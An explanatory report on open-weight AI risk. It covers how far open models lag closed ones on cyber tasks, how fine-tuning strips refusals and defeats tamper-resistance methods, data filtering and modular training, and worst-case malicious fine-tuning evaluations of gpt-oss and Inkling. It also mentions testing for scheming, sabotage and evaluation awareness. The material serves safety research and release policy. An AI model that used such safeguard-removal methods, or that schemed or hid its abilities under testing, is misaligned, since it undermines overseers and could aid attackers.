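Wide access to models could plausibly help defenders in software, because a company can use a model to search its own code for flaws before attackers find them. The company also has the full source code and the designers' knowledge, which an attacker may lack. Once it has written a fix, it can send the fix to every customer at almost no cost.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected American companies early access to the closed model Mythos Preview. A study compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The selected companies disclosed about 120 per cent more software flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele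 americane de top*. Anthropic chose the participants, and the study counted disclosed flaws, not attacks prevented.

This is evidence that strong models help defenders find flaws, but these defenders had the model before the public did. An open release gives access to companies that Anthropic would never select, such as small firms and Chinese ones, but everyone gets the model at once, so the selected companies lose their head start.

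Attackers have become much faster too. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report puts the median time from the discovery of a vulnerability to a working attack at well below 24 hours. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND found a median of 22 days, although the two figures are not directly comparable. A published fix can reveal a flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program. Cloud companies may be able to update their servers within hours, while a hospital with old equipment may need months and remain exposed during that time.

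Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, as Amodei warned in his July post for Anthropic. Computers can copy and install a software fix, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people. An open model might speed up vaccine design without doing much to speed up testing, production or delivery.

Attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and it is uncertain how far AI can reduce those needs. But if a capable model reduces them sharply, as Amodei worries it could, publishing that model would help attackers immediately and defenders only later. The case for open models in cybersecurity therefore does not extend to biology without separate evidence.

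### How long defenders have to prepare

The best closed models usually gain a capability before open ones do. Defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to find flaws and strengthen their systems. The length of the lag depends on which abilities researchers test.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security experience and others for an expert with more than ten years of it. The second used simulated networks, including one that required a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

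On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from February. On the simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release.

Other estimates cover different models and tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) measures that model's overall capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

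| Open model | Type of test | Time behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities overall | About 8 months | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
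| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025. Epoch's later figure for GLM-5.3 is not evidence that the gap has kept narrowing, but the two organisations use different tests. AISI is less certain of its results from simulated networks than of those from narrow tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

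Open models were also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was noticeably weaker on the simulated attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Extra attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always fails at the same step.

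In November 2026, the testing company Vals found a fairly small gap between a restricted model and an open one in another pair of simulated networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent, Mediafax reports. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, with OpenAI's model achieving 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieving 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

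Closed models have since improved again. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The typical run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result does not show that they could reliably defeat a well-defended organisation.

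OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models trail it by the four to seven months AISI measured in July, one could match its cyber skills between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, and AISI warns that past gaps do not show whether open models will repeat the large advances closed models made from April 2026. Even so, organisations that need a year to replace vulnerable systems would be unwise to assume they have longer than that estimate suggests.

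Many organisations will get less time than these figures imply. Companies in Project Glasswing and Daybreak can test their systems with restricted models before an open equivalent appears. Companies outside such programmes may have to wait for the open model, which attackers can download the same day.

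## Which safeguards survive when users can change the weights?

Most safeguards that developers build into open models do not survive a determined effort to remove them. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data has held up best, because a user who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model from scratch. However, the strongest evidence for filtering comes from models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

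### Why a trained refusal is only a default

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of existing capabilities.

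Refusal is learned behaviour, so anyone with the weights can change it through further training, whereas users of a closed service have to find a prompt that gets round it. Refusals in an open model are therefore only a default setting, which users can change just as they can switch off a guard model.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well safeguards resist tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Each altered model also had to keep at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general knowledge test, since a damaged model would be of little use to an attacker. Tampering could raise every model's score on harmful requests above 0.74. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion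 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models were no safer.

The default is still worth having because most people don't want to change it. But they can weaken it by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A single altered copy can also spread to many users, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai.

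### How the safety gap grows with model size

The safety gap is a model's dangerous-capability score with its safeguards removed minus its score as released. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, calculate the score from two measurements:

dangerous-capability score = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which asks harmless questions about science related to such weapons. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. For biology, Dombrowski and colleagues used 283 such requests.

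Researchers tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55 to 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards barely affected it. Most models answered fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests as released, but up to 95 per cent without safeguards.

Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 4 per cent of requests as released and 95 per cent after someone removes their refusals. The smallest model's score would rise from 0.022 to 0.523, a gap of about 0.50. The largest model's would rise from 0.034 to 0.808, a gap of about 0.77. The largest model has the wider gap because it contains more knowledge, even though both models' refusals are equally effective as released.

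The results followed this pattern in both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The released models' scores stayed roughly level as size increased, except for one Llama model that complied more often than the rest. A developer who tested only the released versions could therefore conclude that the largest model was no more dangerous than the smallest.

The score is a rough substitute for a test of real weapons assistance, which would be dangerous to publish. A model that complied with every request and guessed every answer would score about 0.25, because each question has four options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer got 46 per cent of the biology questions right. Multiplying the two measurements also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. If it is less accurate on the dangerous ones, the score exaggerates the risk.

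The gap can be misleading if a developer reports it alone. A model with no safeguards has a gap of zero, however dangerous it is. Readers need both scores to tell whether a small gap means that the safeguards are hard to remove, that the model has little relevant knowledge, or that it never refused in the first place.

### Filtering hazardous text from the training data

A developer can try to lower the second score by filtering hazardous material out of the text before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered the training text differently for each.

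Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms taken from a collection of about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up about 92 per cent of the main collection.
2. A small AI classifier checked the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main collection and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase of training. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0 per cent of the documents in that phase. The classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

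The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on a version of the biology test that did not show them the alternative answers. They showed no loss of ability on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and 53 subjects outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are adjusted once. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as the defences that the researchers had added to finished models for comparison.

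One of these defences was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This difference is consistent with the earlier experiment by Che and colleagues, in which fine-tuning recovered knowledge that a Llama model appeared to have lost.

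In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a modest barrier. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and someone who can run that much training can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. They note that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to require scarcer expertise. But they do not know how much of that material an attacker would need. A wealthy organisation with its own biologists might be able to obtain both the material and the computing power.

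### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone gives it a text containing that fact. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert should find easy with a particular scientific abstract but hard without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

This matters more as models gain tools that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little if a person can find the same text with an ordinary search. It could still help by finding, combining and explaining many sources. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with no background in a subject might do this less well, because human experts search more effectively than novices. They know of no direct test of this in large models, so it is unclear how much protection filtering gives when a model has a good search tool.

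Combining two defences helped in some cases. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when given the abstract. But no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

The researchers also tried to teach the models false information about biological threats. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added these versions to the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even inaccurate documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

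### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in a small part of the data, as is true of much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A developer can remove specialised papers on enhancing viruses and still train the model on plenty of text about medicine, school biology and other subjects.

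Offensive cybersecurity is much harder to separate from useful work. Attackers look for mistakes in how a program handles memory, passwords or untrusted data, and programmers have to understand the same mistakes to avoid them. A filter that removed every discussion of them would make the model worse at writing secure software. If it removed only complete attack programs, a capable model might still construct an attack from general programming knowledge. The model could also run its attempts and use the errors to correct them, which is much quicker than a laboratory experiment.

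Casper and colleagues write that filtering may not be able to separate closely connected abilities, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. Z.ai seems to have found a similar connection in GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues cite the company's August 2026 announcement of the model, which has both "Frontier Coding" and "Emergent Cyber Capabilities" in its title. The title suggests that the model's attack skills developed along with its programming ability, though it does not show how.

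Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime. *Safety Pretraining* describes models whose developers filtered or rewrote harmful web text and added examples of refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a difficult laboratory procedure, but not to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

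Casper and colleagues report that removing a whole scientific field from training data has produced more durable protection than removing a narrow topic. But broad filters also discard more harmless text, so a developer of a medical model may have to choose between useful knowledge and stronger protection.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Developers would prefer a defence they could add after training, so that they could protect an existing model without paying to retrain it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a well-known method of this kind. During safety training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack recovers less of the unwanted behaviour. Its designers used it both to restrict weapons knowledge and to preserve refusals, and reported that it was the first method to withstand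 the attacks in their tests.

Later tests were less favourable. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues examined TAR and a similar defence. They found, as cited by Dombrowski and colleagues, that small changes to an attack's settings could defeat safeguards presented as tamper-resistant. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and one by Che and colleagues also found that TAR made models less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to preserve.

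Casper and colleagues describe this as a field-wide problem. Designers of defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other teams' tests, even the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps. A step can include several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the independent results are clearly weaker. Designers can easily overestimate a defence if they test it mainly against attacks they anticipated when building it.

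Hossain and colleagues made the comparison fairer by searching for each attack's most effective settings on each model. The table shows their results for three versions of Llama 3 8B. CRL is a newer method related to circuit breaking.

| Version | Highest harmfulness score after tampering | General knowledge score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
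| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR made the model somewhat harder to misuse but greatly reduced its general ability. About eight percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood every attack while preserving the model's abilities. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79, but made no difference to the other two.

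The defences did better against weaker attacks. Against an attack limited to 64 steps and data that was 98 per cent harmless, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. CRL also reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Such methods could help companies that adapt a model in good faith, even if they do little to stop a determined attacker.

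Their benchmark covers defences that make a model refuse, so it is not evidence against data filtering. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can prevent a released model from acquiring a chosen capability when someone trains it on new data. Such a method would address a weakness of filtering, which removes knowledge but does not in itself prevent a model from learning it later. Given the experience with TAR, developers would be wise to wait for independent tests before relying on it.

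### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

A developer who filters training data must decide before training what to leave out. A company that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public would have to train two models. Modular training is meant to avoid this by keeping risky knowledge in a separate part of a single model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) describes Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. In ordinary training, each example can change weights throughout the model, so knowledge of viruses becomes mixed with everything else. GRAM directs what the model learns from a hazardous subject into a module reserved for that subject. The developer can later switch the module off, and the rest of the model should behave as if it had never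 trained on the hazardous text.

On a closed service, the developer could switch a module on for users it trusts. If an open model contained the module, anyone could switch it on, so the developer would have to delete it before publishing the weights, as AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* proposes. The developer could still offer the complete model to vetted users through its own service, but it would have to protect the withheld module from theft.

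Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They found that one model with removable modules could approximate several models, each trained without a different category of dangerous data. Training one model instead of several could save a developer a great deal of money. AE Studio reports that Dario Amodei cited the research as promising in his July 2026 statement on open weights.

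Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the most advanced systems. The experiments measured how well the models predicted the next token in a text, which does not show how much help a model would be with a real task. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate. Cybersecurity could be difficult for GRAM for the same reason it is difficult for filtering. If a model without the module behaves like a filtered model, it can presumably still use hazardous information from the prompt.

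### Encryption and hardware locks

Some researchers want to prevent people from running or changing a model without permission, whatever knowledge the model contains. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this, all still at an early stage.

A hardware lock ties a model to particular secure processors, which check that they are authorised to run it before doing so. Tse and colleagues mention a related proposal to encrypt the weights and have the processor manage the keys. These schemes would require specialised equipment, which smaller developers and users might not be able to afford. They would also need to work on the many kinds of hardware people now use to run open models.

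Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of preparing requests for it. Users could run it on their own machines, but would need the developer's service for every request. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

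In the third approach, split deployment, the developer releases most of a model but keeps some layers on its own servers. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows generation. An attacker might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers do not yet know how many the developer would have to withhold to prevent this.

All three approaches give the developer back some control by making the model less open. Casper and colleagues do not consider such releases open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. Hospitals that need to work offline and researchers who want to examine every layer would lose an important advantage. The approaches could still be useful as a step before a full release.

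### Small-scale results and frontier models

Data filtering has a simple mechanism, costs little compared with training, and has produced encouraging results for more than one team. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, while useful abilities remained. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences currently available, though they recommend combining it with others.

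These results leave open whether filtering would make a leading open model safe. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models reached 50 per cent on the standard biology test, and did not try to match the best models of the same size. The models handled only text and were not trained as chatbots or agents. The researchers designed both the filter and the attacks on it. They acknowledge that a different attack might succeed, and the history of TAR is a good reason for other teams to try.

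Larger models may also need stricter filters. They can learn more from each example, so the few hazardous documents that a filter misses might be enough to teach them a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues add that a model might develop such an ability by combining harmless information that no filter would remove. They also report that OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, one of the few cases involving a widely used open model. It is hard to tell whether the method failed or OpenAI applied it badly, because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it.

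Özcan and colleagues describe built-in safeguards as promising but early-stage and technically demanding, which is a fair judgement of both filtering and modular training. A convincing test would require someone to filter the training data for a model near the frontier, publish the details and let independent teams attack the model. This would be expensive, because a developer may discover that a filter was too weak only after training the model, and might then have to start again.

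## How should a model be tested and released in stages?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from them. The developer can then widen access in stages before releasing the weights, while it can still monitor use and withdraw the model. OpenAI and the AI company Thinking Machines have published tests of this kind, but few other developers have, and the field has not agreed which results should stop a release.

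### Why refusal tests understate the risk

Developers of open models have often estimated a model's potential for harm by measuring how often it refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main flaw in this approach, which is that it tests the model as released, while an attacker can train the model to stop refusing or to become better at a harmful task.

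Further training greatly changed the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it always refused. After further training, it scored above the researchers' estimate of about 20 per cent for human experts.

### How a worst-case test proceeds

A worst-case test imitates what an attacker could do with the downloaded weights. OpenAI's version had four main steps:

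1. Define the attacker. The team assumed a group with technical expertise, the ability to collect relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.
2. Remove the refusals. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers and adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact.
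3. Train the model for the harmful task. The team collected specialist material and practice problems, gave the model tools such as a web browser, and rewarded success.
4. Compare the result with human experts, where possible, and with models that people can already use.

A "worst-case" test may miss the worst case, because it measures only the best attack the testers can devise with the time and data they have. A real attacker may do better. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

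The first step, defining the attacker, affects all the later ones because a student with a laptop and a state laboratory could do very different things with the same weights. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague or unstated. He proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer that has written down its assumptions cannot wait for the scores and then choose an attacker that makes the model look safer. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason.

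Expert groups now recommend testing open models for the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that this requires analysing what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, consider such tests necessary before release.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study was the first large example. It covered biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, because the team thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level of that ability. For biology, the team trained the model on specialist questions, on web research, and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

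The team compared the altered model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Result for gpt-oss after malicious training |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
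| Finding errors in biological protocols | Below o3 and human experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Below o3; no clear difference from the three open models |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below o3; clearly above the other open models |
| Four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3; 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
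| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Below o3; no clear gain from the training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, for any model tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already possible. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

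The cyber training achieved little because the original model already attempted every task, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

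The team did not give the other open models the same malicious training or tools as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. This makes OpenAI's conclusion more cautious. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were simple, and the team did not try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. OpenAI was also testing its own product, apart from SecureBio's contribution.

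### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines carried out a similar assessment in 2026 before releasing the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of tests.

The company's internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cybersecurity, and ordinary misuse, including tasks in which the model could use tools. Another set of tests paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. These pairs show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones or refuses anything on a sensitive subject.

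Four outside organisations then received early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models recognised they were being tested.

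Finally, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. The variants performed comparably to existing open models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

Inkling had more outside testers than gpt-oss, and they examined a wider range of harms, but the fine-tuning appears to have been less demanding. Thinking Machines describes training that removed refusals, which is only the second step of OpenAI's method. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. Removing refusals lets testers measure what a model already knows, but not what an attacker could teach it. Thinking Machines' post also gives no scores, so readers cannot check how close Inkling came to the strongest open models.

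The results also depend on the comparison group. In some areas, the outside testers asked whether Inkling's safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. A developer with weak safeguards can pass that test if its competitors' safeguards are equally weak.

### How rarely developers test this way

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) argues that developers mostly rely on tests designed for closed models, which miss risks specific to open weights. The paper proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches and reviews 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of its criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

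Casper and colleagues likewise knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. This is partly because fine-tuning a large model for each kind of attack takes far more computing power than asking it a list of questions, and little shared infrastructure exists for the work. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

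Outside groups can fill some of the gap after release. In SaferAI's 2026 evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks. Its abilities in both cybersecurity and biology trailed those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by a few months, The Next Web reports. Claude refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not complete that test. Two models with similar abilities can therefore pose very different risks as released. Refusals can also hide a model's abilities from the people assessing it.

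According to NIST, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that it may be more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did well on narrow technical tasks but completed none of the open-ended research objectives. Its overall cyber ability was roughly similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it was less reliable. Its main weakness was sustaining long operations.

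These findings help companies decide whether to run GLM-5.2 and help defenders prepare for it, but they came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish the weights.

### What a release adds to existing risk

A worst-case test shows what a model can do, but not how much its release would increase risk. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may already have a suitable open model, a closed service or a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which it defines as how much a model increases the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or earlier technology such as web search. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus in favour of this approach.

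*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. For a model that can find software flaws, they would look roughly like this:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack what, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Examine existing defences, such as software updates and security monitoring.
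4. Provide evidence of what publishing the weights would add.
5. Assess how difficult it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Developers can approximate the fourth step with test scores:

added capability = worst-case score of the new model − best score already available

Suppose a new model scores 62 out of 100 after malicious training, and the best existing open model scores 60. The release adds two points. If the best closed model scores 70, that full score exaggerates what attackers can already do, because they have to get round the model's filters and avoid having their account closed. Someone running the open model faces neither obstacle, so the release could still help attackers even if a developer points to the closed model's higher score to claim that it adds nothing. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both kinds of model and gave o3's biology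 score without refusals, as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from it.

The subtraction also leaves out cost and ease of use. Two models with the same score pose different risks if one needs a $260,000 server and the other runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines accounted for this by asking whether Inkling would make dangerous capabilities easier to use, as well as whether it extended them.

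Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse of open models and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They considered the evidence for such risk weak in several areas, but expected the risk to change with models' abilities and society's defences. Defenders of open models sometimes cite the review as evidence that the marginal risk is low, which goes further than its main finding. Kapoor and colleagues were also writing when Llama 2 was a prominent open model, so their judgement of the evidence does not settle how large the marginal risk is for models released in 2026.

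### How small additions accumulate

A limit on marginal risk can permit a large increase in total risk if developers apply it to each release separately. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability, and a rule lets each new model score up to three points higher than the best available. Ten developers release models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last. Every model passes, but the highest available score rises from 50 to 70.

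The result depends on what the rule compares each model with.

| Rule | Releases that pass | Best open score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 3 points above the best available model | All ten | 70 |
| The same, with an absolute ceiling of 65 | The first seven | 64 |
| No more than 3 points above the original score of 50 | The first | 52 |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump, so they advise developers to also consider absolute risk. Thinking Machines' reasoning about Inkling has the same weakness. The company argued that defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level, and the next developer could make the same argument by counting Inkling among those models.

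Progress in closed models can loosen the limit further if a developer uses them as the baseline, because each new closed model makes the next open release look less dangerous by comparison. AISI found open models catching up on cyber capabilities during a period when closed models were also improving rapidly. A score that was alarming at the start of that period could have seemed ordinary by the end.

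A developer might reply that its own restraint would change very little. If it withholds a model that scores 62 and a competitor publishes an equivalent one a month later, attackers wait a month, and the first developer loses customers. Zhang notes that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages any one developer from holding back.

This reply is fairly persuasive when a comparable model is already public, as Thinking Machines believed in Inkling's case. It is less persuasive for the developer of the strongest open model, because nobody can be sure when a competitor will match it, and the delay until then may be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. All ten developers in the example could also make the same argument, so it can justify every step towards 70. That makes it a better reason for a ceiling that applies to everyone than for each developer to ignore the total.

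### What each stage of release can reveal

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before giving up control of the model. Thinking Machines suggests beginning with a small group of users, moving to monitored access for the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. It also recommends giving vetted people more technical access along the way.

The company does not specify what evidence each stage should require, so the last column of the table lists the evidence that each stage's purpose implies.

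| Stage | What it can reveal | What would justify wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders send requests | Flaws in their systems that the model can find | They have fixed the serious flaws, and users have installed the updates |
| Vetted users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | How much training improves a dangerous skill | The improvement stays below a limit that the developer set beforehand |
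| Vetted researchers examine the weights | How the safeguards fail, and what the model can do without them | Independent teams confirm the developer's worst-case results |
| The public uses a monitored service | Kinds of misuse that nobody predicted | The misuse would cause little harm even without monitoring |

In Project Glasswing, participants with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic. Anthropic did not plan this as a step towards publishing the weights, but a developer of open models could use the same method for the first stage of a release.

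Hosted fine-tuning can supply evidence that ordinary requests cannot, because customers train the model in ways the developer did not anticipate. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this stage. It acknowledges that users can do more harm with fine-tuning than with ordinary requests.

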